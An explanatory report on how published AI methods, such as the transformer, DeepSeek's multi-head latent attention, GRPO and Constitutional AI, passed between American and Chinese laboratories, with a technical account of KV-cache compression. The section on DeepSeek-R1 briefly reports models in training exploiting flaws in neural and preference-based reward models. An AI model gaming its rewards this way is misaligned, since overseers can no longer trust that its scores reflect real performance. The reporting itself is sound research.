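# The two-way flow of published AI research between American and Chinese laboratories

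## How a published method passes from one laboratory to another

American and Chinese AI developers build many of their models with methods that researchers in the other country have published. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design that most of today's chatbots still use. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, built its models on that design and in 2024 introduced a change to it, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which cuts the memory a model needs while it generates text. In July 2026 the American chip company AMD released the model Instella-MoE. In *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, Raschka describes the model's attention as DeepSeek-style MLA with an added gate.

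Published research here means papers, technical reports and code that anyone may read and reuse. Many firms also release open weights, the trained numbers of a model, which others can download, run and modify. A firm may release these with or without explaining how it trained the model.

### What the methods act on

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

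A transformer is a stack of similar layers. Each has two parts: attention, which lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For attention, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. The output for token *i* is the sum over *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) and *d* is the length of a key. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads.

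The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. The cache can get very large. By Raschka's figures, IBM's Granite 4.1 30B needs 256 KiB per token, or 32 GiB for one text at the model's full length of 131,072 tokens. MLA is one of several methods for shrinking the cache.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, or loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make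 high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models acquire in this stage. DeepSeek's second well-known export, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is an RL method that scores each sampled answer against the others given to the same prompt.

### From disclosure to republication

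How much work a laboratory must do to adopt another's method depends on how the method was disclosed. A paper describes the mechanism and often includes a controlled comparison, which can save other laboratories from searching for the better option themselves. The DeepSeek-V2 paper included tests that Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, reads as showing that MLA slightly outperformed standard attention, while grouped-query attention, Google's earlier way of saving the same memory, did somewhat worse. But papers tend to leave out failures and many smaller choices. When the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba dropped the shared expert, a model component, from its Qwen3 models, it gave no reason. Junyang Lin, one of the developers, later told Raschka that the team had not found a significant enough improvement from it and worried about the cost of running it.

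Code settles many of those smaller choices, because a program has to specify every operation. But it often comes without the training data, and its authors wrote it for their own machines. With open weights, the receiving laboratory can run the model at once and work out its structure, but it cannot recover the data or the training recipe from the weights.

An announcement that a method works can help competitors decide where to experiment, even if it gives few details, but they still have to run the experiments themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic's leaders credited better algorithms, particularly large-scale RL, for much of the recent progress in its Claude models. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times noted that the company did not publish which new algorithms each model uses or how much each one contributes (自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026)).

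Reimplementing a published method can take a lot of work, even when the original developer has held little back. DeepSeek released its V4-Flash model with open weights in April 2026. When AMD's engineers set up training for the same architecture on AMD chips, they spent most of their effort on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic on a particular chip. Their first working version was slow. They have since released the configurations, launch script and benchmarks in an open-source package, so the next team using AMD hardware has much less to do.

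The receiving laboratory must then test the method at scale, which puts small laboratories at a disadvantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of how much more compute (arithmetic operations spent on training) an LSTM, the older type of network, would need to match a transformer. The factor is about 6 for training runs of roughly 10¹⁵ operations, 28 at 10¹⁷, and, by extrapolation, about 91 at the scale at which Google introduced the transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some methods have no benefit in small runs, or even do harm. A laboratory limited to small runs might therefore discard a method that would have helped in a large one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the general point that researchers without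 compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. A paper that reports results from a full-sized model spares the receiver some of this testing, which is one reason publications from large developers are more useful to competitors than the same idea tested on a toy model.

Laboratories usually change the methods they adopt. AMD's team added a gate to DeepSeek's MLA, and also changed how the model's layers pass information to one another so that computation could overlap with communication between chips. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, published in September 2026, describes these changes, and anyone can download a version of the model, *Instella MoE 16B A3B DPO*. DeepSeek's engineers can now study AMD's changes as freely as AMD's engineers studied MLA.

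### Evidence that a laboratory has adopted a method

The best evidence that a method has passed from one laboratory to another is the adopter's own statement, since a company has little reason to claim falsely that it used a foreign developer's work. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE*, for example, names gated MLA as part of the design.

Configuration files and released weights are nearly the strongest evidence that a laboratory has adopted a published method. In December 2025 the French company Mistral released Mistral 3 Large without a technical report. Raschka found that the published model uses the architecture of DeepSeek V3, but with half as many experts, each twice as large. Experts are the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of them. Mistral uses its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and Raschka infers that the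 company probably trained the model from scratch rather than from DeepSeek's weights. This is solid evidence of European adoption, but it doesn't show what American laboratories do.

A configuration file cannot show how a method reached a laboratory. Kimi Linear, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combined MLA with a gate in October 2025, nine months before AMD did. The structure of AMD's model is consistent with AMD having taken the gate from Moonshot or a third party, or having developed it through its own experiments.

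Citations help trace how a method passed between laboratories, but they are weak evidence that a laboratory used it. Researchers also cite work that they only read, compared with their own or rejected, so a reference to a DeepSeek paper shows little more than that they knew of it, unless the surrounding text says they used the method.

A similar architecture is the weakest evidence that one laboratory adopted another's method, because laboratories that read the same literature and face the same memory limits often arrive at similar designs. Raschka calls the architecture of Llama 4 Maverick, from the American company Meta, very similar to that of DeepSeek V3. But Meta kept grouped-query attention, and its model sends each token through two large experts, while DeepSeek's uses nine small ones. DeepSeek also did not invent the mixture of experts, so both companies could have drawn on the same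 earlier work. Olmo 3, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, looks much like Qwen3, but Raschka thinks its designers more likely started from their own Olmo 2. This report therefore treats adoption as documented only when a statement, code or a configuration shows it, and as presumed when the only evidence is a citation or a resemblance.

Developers of closed models sell access over the internet but keep the weights, the configuration and usually the technical details to themselves. Even outside assessors can publish little. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that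 could accelerate other AI developers". The open models of a mostly closed company don't fill the gap either. Raschka, for example, considers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss a custom model and not a copy of GPT-4. An outsider's failure to find a Chinese method in a closed American model is therefore very weak evidence that its developer does not use one. The public record of American adoption is probably incomplete, and it is hard to know how much is missing.

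### Why methods matter beside chips

The amount of compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. The best-known recent estimate of the rate is about sixfold a year. Discussion of the competition between the two countries often centres instead on chips, which determine how much compute a developer can use.

The estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* as

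*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To isolate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used one training recipe within each generation. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

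This number is much less certain than it looks. Llama 2 alone yields a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 yields 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate also relies on the same rate of progress at every scale of compute, which the comparison of transformers with LSTMs makes doubtful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the label is too narrow, because the figure includes gains from better training data. Equations are far easier to share in a paper than datasets, so published methods can explain only part of the sixfold gain.

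Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan uses these models to illustrate how much RL can add without any improvement in pretraining. Outsiders cannot tell how much each method contributed because Anthropic has not published the figures. However, Sam McCandlish, another founder, said on the same day as Kaplan's statement that compute remains important for AI research.

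A published method can partly make up for missing chips, though how far depends on the method. This is a problem for governments that try to slow a competitor by restricting its access to chips. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, nations may be unable to monitor all the compute that matters. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes advances that help at any scale, which hardware controls are unlikely to stop, from those that pay off only with a great deal of compute, which controls may hold back substantially. The second group often contains the largest leaps.

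### Counting the developers that a publication helps

This creates a practical problem for AI safety researchers. A more reliable way to train models to follow written rules, for example, may reduce the risk of accidents, but it may also give every developer who reads about it a more capable product. Sorting research into "safety" and "capabilities" does not solve the problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to draw that line in order to limit how much compute companies spend on capabilities. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification, and preferred to err by counting too much as capabilities work. A researcher deciding whether to publish has to estimate how much the work would help developers, and whether it matters who those developers are.

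Uplift is how much capability a developer gains, or how much time it saves, by using someone else's work. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, a method that halves them is worth log 2/log 6 of a year of progress, or about four and a half months. The real uplift is usually smaller because some laboratories would have found the method themselves a few weeks later, and others lack the chips or engineers to use it.

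The foreign premium is the extra harm a researcher assigns to each unit of uplift because it goes to a foreign competitor rather than a domestic developer. Suppose an American paper saves two American developers and one Chinese developer a month each. With no premium, the researcher counts three months of uplift. With a premium of 100 percent, the Chinese developer's month counts double, for a total of four.

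Return flow is what the original publisher's side gains from methods the other side publishes. If the Chinese developer improves the method and publishes the result, and this saves the two American developers half a month each, the return flow is one month. A researcher who worries that China will overtake the United States would subtract that month from the harm, while one who worries that AI is advancing too fast everywhere would have to add it.

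## What Chinese developers took from Western publications

DeepSeek-V3, a model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, combines parts the company designed with many that researchers in America and Europe had already published. It has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model in enough detail to trace most of its parts to their origins.

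### The components of DeepSeek-V3

| Component | Origin | Year | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, United States | 2017 | Kept the stack of layers, replaced standard attention with MLA and most feed-forward networks with a mixture of experts |
| AdamW | University of Freiburg, Germany | 2017 | Stored the running averages in 16 bits instead of 32 |
| RMSNorm | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | 2019 | Added extra RMSNorm steps after MLA's compressed vectors |
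| SwiGLU | Google, United States | 2020 | Kept the formula, recomputed its output during training to save memory |
| ZeRO memory sharding | Microsoft, United States | 2020 | Used the first of its stages as published |
| Fill-in-the-middle training | OpenAI, United States | 2022 | Applied it to a tenth of the training documents |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, United States | 2022 | Used V3's own votes as the feedback |
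| YaRN context extension | Nous Research, United States, with collaborators | 2023 | Applied it only to the part of each key that carries position |
| Pipeline-parallel training | Sea AI Lab, Singapore, among others | 2023 | Wrote a new schedule, DualPipe |
| Eight-bit (FP8) training | IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | 2019–2024 | Redesigned the scaling and the addition of numbers |

Each layer uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU. RMSNorm keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control as they pass through the stack. It divides each vector *x* of length *d* by its root mean square, √(Σ*x*ᵢ²/*d*), and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Layer normalization, the older method, also subtracts the average first, and *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) describes RMSNorm as the simpler of the two. SwiGLU is part of the feed-forward network, which computes two versions of its input, passes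 one through a smooth curve and multiplies the two entry by entry, so that one version controls how much of the other gets through.

AdamW is the rule for adjusting the weights during training. For each weight, it keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next step. A gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly. In fill-in-the-middle training, the developer moves a passage from the middle of a document to its end, so the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. This is useful in code editors, where programmers often type in the middle of a file. YaRN lets a model handle longer texts than it saw in pretraining. DeepSeek used it in two short phases of 1,000 steps each, extending V3's limit from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000.

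ZeRO and pipeline parallelism spread training over many chips. When several chips train copies of the same model, each would normally store the same AdamW averages. With ZeRO, each chip stores only a share of them. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which then spend part of their time waiting for one another. DeepSeek's DualPipe feeds data in from both ends of the pipeline and lets the chips communicate while they compute. Communication was a particular problem for DeepSeek because it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

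DeepSeek changed FP8 training more than any other method it borrowed. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of sixteen-bit ones, and chips process them faster, but they cover a narrow range. If one value in a large group is extreme, scaling the group to fit it can round many of the others to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to every 128 activations (the intermediate values in the network) and to every block of 128 by 128 weights. It also moved partial sums into a more precise format at regular intervals, because small errors build up over thousands of additions. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of its level under sixteen-bit training.

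Of the techniques Chinese developers borrowed, Constitutional AI is the most relevant to a safety researcher deciding what to publish. Anthropic introduced it to make models less harmful by having a model, rather than human labelers, judge answers against written principles. DeepSeek used the approach for questions without checkable answers and reported that it clearly improved V3's results in subjective evaluations. An American safety paper thus helped a Chinese developer make a better product. It probably also helped make that product better behaved, but DeepSeek's report doesn't give enough information to separate the two effects.

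A count of citations would miss some of what DeepSeek took from Western publications. Its engineers used RMSNorm and SwiGLU without citing the papers that introduced them, presumably because both had become standard. They credited fill-in-the-middle training only to their own earlier model, DeepSeekCoder-V2. A count would also fail to separate American work from other Western work. AdamW and RMSNorm came from European universities, so no American policy on publication would have kept either from DeepSeek.

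### The earlier debt to Llama

The first generation of Chinese open models closely followed a single American design. Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023, and Alibaba released Qwen seven months later. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes adopting LLaMA's approach with some modifications. The team used separate weights for reading tokens in and for predicting them, where many models share one set. They added bias terms, which are learned constants, to the calculation of queries, keys and values, and kept one part of the position calculation at higher precision. For the tokenizer, they started with a vocabulary that OpenAI had released with its open-source tool tiktoken and added common Chinese characters and words, along with vocabulary from other languages, to reach about 152,000 entries.

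Meta had assembled most of that design from other people's work. *LLaMA* (2023) credits GPT-3 for the placement of its normalization, Google's PaLM model for SwiGLU, and GPT-Neo for rotary position embeddings, a method of Chinese origin. Meta's contribution was largely to choose a combination and show that it worked in models of up to 65 billion weights. Developers who started from that combination could skip much of the work of testing proposed changes to the transformer themselves. Türkoğlu (2026) recounts in *The novelty exposed* that an earlier study tested many such proposals in one shared program and found that most of them did not help.

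On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen with 14 billion weights scored 66.3, against 55.0 for Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and 69.8 for Llama 2 with 70 billion. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese examination questions, the same Qwen model scored 72.1, against 41.4 for the smaller Llama. Because Qwen and Llama 2 had such similar architectures, these gaps probably came mainly from data and training, which Alibaba had to supply itself.

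DeepSeek's first general-purpose models, which it described in *DeepSeek LLM* in January 2024, largely followed Llama in their use of RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings. The larger model also used Google's grouped-query attention and had 95 layers, compared with 80 in the largest Llama 2. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) four months later, in DeepSeek-V2.

Chinese developers also drew on Western research into planning large training runs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's loss falls as developers add weights, data or compute. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published an influential version with colleagues at OpenAI in 2020. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. As Türkoğlu describes, they checked their answer by training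 a smaller model on more data and comparing it with a larger one trained with the same compute. Bai and colleagues cited this work on the importance of a large dataset.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's researchers gave quite different advice. The best model size grows in proportion to *C*ᵃ and the best amount of data in proportion to *C*ᵇ, where *C* is compute and *a* + *b* = 1. OpenAI's researchers estimated *a* at 0.73, and DeepMind's at about 0.49. With a hundred times more compute, a developer who followed OpenAI would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data, while one who followed DeepMind would increase both about tenfold.

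DeepSeek repeated the experiment on three datasets. The value of *a* was 0.450 on its early data, 0.524 on an improved later version, and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a smaller public dataset that its researchers considered better still. They concluded that the better the data, the more of any extra compute should go into a larger model, and suggested that this might explain why earlier studies had disagreed. They also measured a model's size by the arithmetic it performs per token instead of by its number of weights, and fitted formulas for how the best batch size and learning rate change with compute. DeepSeek took the question and the experimental method from the Western papers, but it had to find the right numbers itself because they depended on its own data. It then published its formulas, making them available to American developers too.

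### OpenAI's o1 and the work behind DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering and did far better than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

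DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, with open weights and a paper that later appeared in *Nature*. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems and o1 solved 79.2 percent. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team trained the model and which methods failed.

The team rewarded the model for correct answers, using a program that compared its final answer with the correct one for mathematics and ran a set of tests for code. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself. The team avoided using a neural network to judge these answers because, in large reinforcement learning runs, a model tends to find wrong answers that such a judge accepts.

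Developers usually train a model on worked examples written by people before they begin RL. DeepSeek skipped this step for a first version, R1-Zero, on the theory that human examples might limit the strategies the model tried. It applied RL directly to the raw V3 model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempted answers per question. The share of AIME problems that R1-Zero solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

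The same approach had failed early in the project on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The team saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights. Davidson warns that small tests can be misleading, as these were.

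Two of DeepSeek's other failures began with ideas from Western publications. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had written about process reward models, which score each step of an argument instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model in training could also earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring model, as it could with other neural scoring models. The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go programs to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

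R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to follow. DeepSeek fixed this by training R1 in several stages. It began with a few thousand readable examples, ran RL with an added reward for keeping to one language, and then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. A second round of RL covered general helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that round, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

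Knowing that o1 existed probably spared DeepSeek's researchers some doubt but very little engineering work. A laboratory that had seen two small models fail, and had never heard of o1, might reasonably have dropped the idea. If DeepSeek's early failures came after o1 was announced in September 2024, which the paper doesn't specify, its researchers had a good reason to blame the size of the models rather than the method. But the announcement did not stop them from trying process rewards and tree search. Nor did it give them the idea of using RL for mathematics, since they had published GRPO, the algorithm they used for R1, in February 2024. It seems plausible that knowing about o1 saved them a few months, though nobody has measured this.

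Guo and colleagues also tested whether the ability to reason could have come from text written by o1. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was available to anyone outside OpenAI. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's standard version. This is good evidence that RL can produce such an improvement without examples from o1. The result is somewhat at odds with the team's failure on an earlier 7-billion-weight model, although Qwen2-Math had the advantage of specialising in mathematics. The test also cannot rule out that V3, the much larger model behind R1, learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models, but says it did not include these answers on purpose.

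OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but o1's lead over published models on the AIME lasted only about four months. DeepSeek's paper then gave other developers, including American ones, a working method and a list of approaches to avoid.

### Copying, independence and the cost of a missing paper

The claim that Chinese progress is mere copying fits the first Qwen much better than DeepSeek-V3. The table shows that DeepSeek used several methods more or less as published but redesigned others, particularly FP8 training and the pipeline schedule. It omits DeepSeek's own inventions, such as MLA and a way of balancing work among experts without an extra term in the loss. Meta also reused SwiGLU and AdamW, so reusing them is not peculiar to Chinese developers.

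The opposite claim, that Chinese developers advance independently, is weaker. Without the transformer, DeepSeek's V3 would have needed an entirely different design. Even DeepSeek's inventions mostly modify published ideas. MLA is a form of attention, and DualPipe builds on earlier pipeline schedules.

A table of components can show where V3's parts came from, but not how much each side contributed to its performance, because developers rarely test their changes one at a time. Türkoğlu examined 40 reports on open-weight models from around the world and found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison in which the developer changed that one part and kept model size, data and training length the same.

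A somewhat easier question is what a developer would have done without a particular paper. Without the RMSNorm paper, the developer would fairly clearly have used layer normalization, which researchers had described in 2016. Bai and colleagues replaced layer normalization with RMSNorm in Qwen and reported equivalent performance and better efficiency. The paper therefore saved Qwen some computing time and probably did little for the model's abilities. V3 uses RMSNorm in every layer, but that prominence is a poor guide to how much the technique helped.

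YaRN also had a substitute. Rotary embeddings mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, some pairs quickly and others slowly. In texts much longer than the training texts, the slow pairs reach angles the model wasn't trained on. YaRN scales those angles back into the trained range and leaves the fast pairs unchanged, since they help the model tell neighbouring words apart. The first Qwen used an earlier technique called NTK-aware interpolation, which also preserves the fast pairs and requires no further training. Its inventor had released it online in 2023 under the name bloc97. Without the YaRN paper, DeepSeek could have started from this technique and tuned it, though its models might have needed more training steps or performed worse on long texts.

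In both cases, though, the substitute was also public. A foreign competitor would therefore lose a great deal if the whole field stopped publishing, but may lose very little if a single researcher withholds a paper like these. The transformer is an exception, because its nearest substitute, the LSTM, would have needed many times more compute to match it. Few papers are like that, and it is hard to recognise one before publication.

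### What newer Chinese models still borrow

Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, still has much in common with Llama. Türkoğlu compared the code for the two models in Transformers, a widely used library maintained by the company Hugging Face. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. These changes add QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys to keep training stable. Alibaba's report credits QK-norm to a 2023 paper by researchers at Google. The report on the previous generation, Qwen2, likewise credits Google for grouped-query attention. The number of changed lines doesn't measure how much the difference matters, because a few lines of code can have a large effect on training.

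The same library shows roughly which models other developers build on. Of the 43 language-model architectures added between January and mid-November 2026, 38 took at least two of their three main blocks of code from an earlier model. Over the library's whole history, Llama is the most common source, with 80 borrowed blocks in 47 architectures. Two Chinese models come next, DeepSeek-V3 with 13 blocks and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 with 12, ahead of France's Mistral with 10. Türkoğlu cautions that these figures measure the reuse of code, not influence on design, and that since about 2024 the library has encouraged contributors to write new models as edits of old ones.

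## Multi-head latent attention and its adopters

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in May 2024 to shrink the KV cache, something Google researchers had been working on since 2019. Mistral in France, AMD in the United States and Sarvam in India have since built models with MLA, while most large American open-weight models reduce the cache's memory use in other ways.

### Why the cache is a problem

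In standard attention, every head in every layer stores one key and one value for each token. The cache therefore takes up

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for every token of text. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each and 128 numbers per head. With standard attention and two bytes per number, it would need 3,997,696 bytes per token, or 3,904 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A single text of 131,072 tokens would fill 488 GiB, more than three quarters of the space that V3's 671 billion weights take up at one byte each.

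The cache also slows the model down. To produce one token, the chip must read the whole cache, but it does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) calculated that the ratio of memory access to arithmetic during generation is roughly *n*/*d* + 1/*b*, where *n* is the length of the text, *d* is the width of the model and *b* is the number of texts the chip processes together. If the ratio is close to 1, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, because it can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than it can fetch numbers. Processing more texts together reduces 1/*b*, since they all use the same weights, but not *n*/*d*, because each text has its own cache.

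### Google's solution: heads that share

Shazeer, then at Google, proposed multi-query attention. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads in a layer share keys and values, which divides the *n*/*d* term by the number of heads. He tested this on a small translation model with eight heads, widening its feed-forward layers to keep the total number of weights the same. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and translation quality on the standard BLEU scale fell from 27.7 to 27.5. Models that kept standard attention but had fewer or smaller heads did worse.

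Multi-query attention was harder to use in larger models. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, trained several models with it from scratch. The loss jumped repeatedly, and training broke down as soon as they fine-tuned the models on tasks with long inputs. As a compromise, they proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. GQA is the same as multi-query attention when there is only one group, and the same as standard attention when each head has its own group.

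To test GQA, Ainslie and colleagues converted Google's T5-XXL model. They averaged the matrices that produce the keys and values within each group, then trained the model for another 5 percent of its original pretraining steps. The version with eight groups scored an average of 47.1 on seven tests of summarising, translating and answering questions, compared with 47.2 for the original and 46.6 for a multi-query version. It took 0.28 seconds per sample, while the original took 1.51 and the multi-query version 0.24. The team lacked the compute to train a GQA model of that size from scratch, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when used from the start.

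### How MLA compresses keys and values

MLA gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out the steps. In each layer, a token arrives as a vector *h* of 7,168 numbers. The model multiplies it by a learned matrix *D* to get a much shorter vector, the latent:

*c* = *D* *h*

The latent has 512 numbers. Each head *i* has two more learned matrices, which expand the latent into that head's key and value:

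*k*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ *c*  and  *v*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ *c*

The 128 heads together derive 32,768 numbers from 512. Training adjusts all of these matrices together, so the model learns a compression that preserves the information that most helps it predict text. The model stores only *c* and a short key for position.

If the model followed these steps literally, it would have to rebuild the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it produced a new one. It can avoid this by changing the order of the multiplications. The score of an earlier token in head *i* is

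*q*ᵢ · (*U*ᵢ *c*) = (*U*ᵢᵀ *q*ᵢ) · *c*

so the model can multiply the current query by *U*ᵢᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent. The same trick works for the values. The weighted sum of *V*ᵢ*c* over all earlier tokens equals *V*ᵢ times the weighted sum of the latents, so the model can add up the latents first and expand the total once. As *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, a developer can also merge the expansion matrices into the query and output matrices. *U* then becomes part of the calculation of the query, and *V* part of the layer's output step.

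In this form, MLA closely resembles multi-query attention, because all the heads read the same stored vector. But that vector is much longer than an ordinary key, and each head has its own learned way of reading it. As a result, each head of V3 performs 1,088 multiplications for every earlier token, compared with 256 for a standard head of the same size. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile as long as the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory, but it can become excessive with long texts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLA's computation typically takes up most of V3's running time on such texts.

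### Why position needs its own key

Rotary embeddings get in the way of this shortcut, because they rotate each query and key according to the token's position. If *R*ₜ is the rotation at position *t*, the score between the current token *t* and an earlier token *s* becomes

(*R*ₜ *q*) · (*R*ₛ *U* *c*) = *q* · (*R*ₛ₋ₜ *U* *c*)

The rotation now sits between the query and *U* and changes with the distance between two tokens, so the model can no longer combine *U* with the query once and use the result for the whole text. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's workaround to this conflict between rotation and compression.

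DeepSeek left the compressed keys unrotated and added a small separate position key that all heads share. The model computes this 64-number key directly from *h*, rotates it and stores it beside the latent. Each query gets a matching 64-number part, and the model adds the position score to the content score. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* gives the resulting formula in the form that chips compute, which uses only the stored latents and position keys.

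V3 therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer for each token. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that comes to 70,272 bytes per token. The table compares this with what the same model would store using the other methods.

| Type of attention | Numbers stored per layer and token | KiB per token | GiB for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 32,768 | 3,904 | 488 |
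| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 244 | 30.5 |
| MLA | 576 | 68.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 30.5 | 3.8 |

MLA stores a 57th as much as standard attention, but GQA is the fairer comparison because most developers had already adopted it. MLA's cache is smaller than that of GQA with eight groups by a factor of about 3.6. With 305 GiB of free memory, a company could handle 10 texts of this length at once using GQA, or 35 using MLA. Multi-query attention would save even more memory, so the case for MLA also depends on how well the models perform.

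Comparisons between whole models can make the saving look larger. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses GQA and caches 7.3 times as much data per token. But Llama has 126 layers, about twice as many as V3, so the ratio per layer is roughly half that.

### DeepSeek's evidence for MLA

DeepSeek compared types of attention in its DeepSeek-V2 paper. For the older methods, it trained three models of about 7 billion weights each from scratch. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model with standard attention scored 45.2, the one with GQA 41.2 and the one with multi-query attention 37.9. It tested MLA against standard attention on mixture-of-experts models instead. At about 16 billion weights, MLA scored 50.0 and standard attention 48.7. At about 250 billion, the scores were 59.0 and 57.5, and MLA's cache was 4 percent the size of standard attention's.

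Raschka considers these results a much stronger argument for MLA than the memory it saves. However, neither experiment tested both MLA and GQA in the same model. DeepSeek also found a much larger performance loss from GQA than Google had, most likely because Google converted a finished model and tested it mainly on summarising, while DeepSeek trained from scratch and tested knowledge. Later reviews add little independent evidence. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), for example, states that MLA performs better than standard attention, but cites DeepSeek's own paper.

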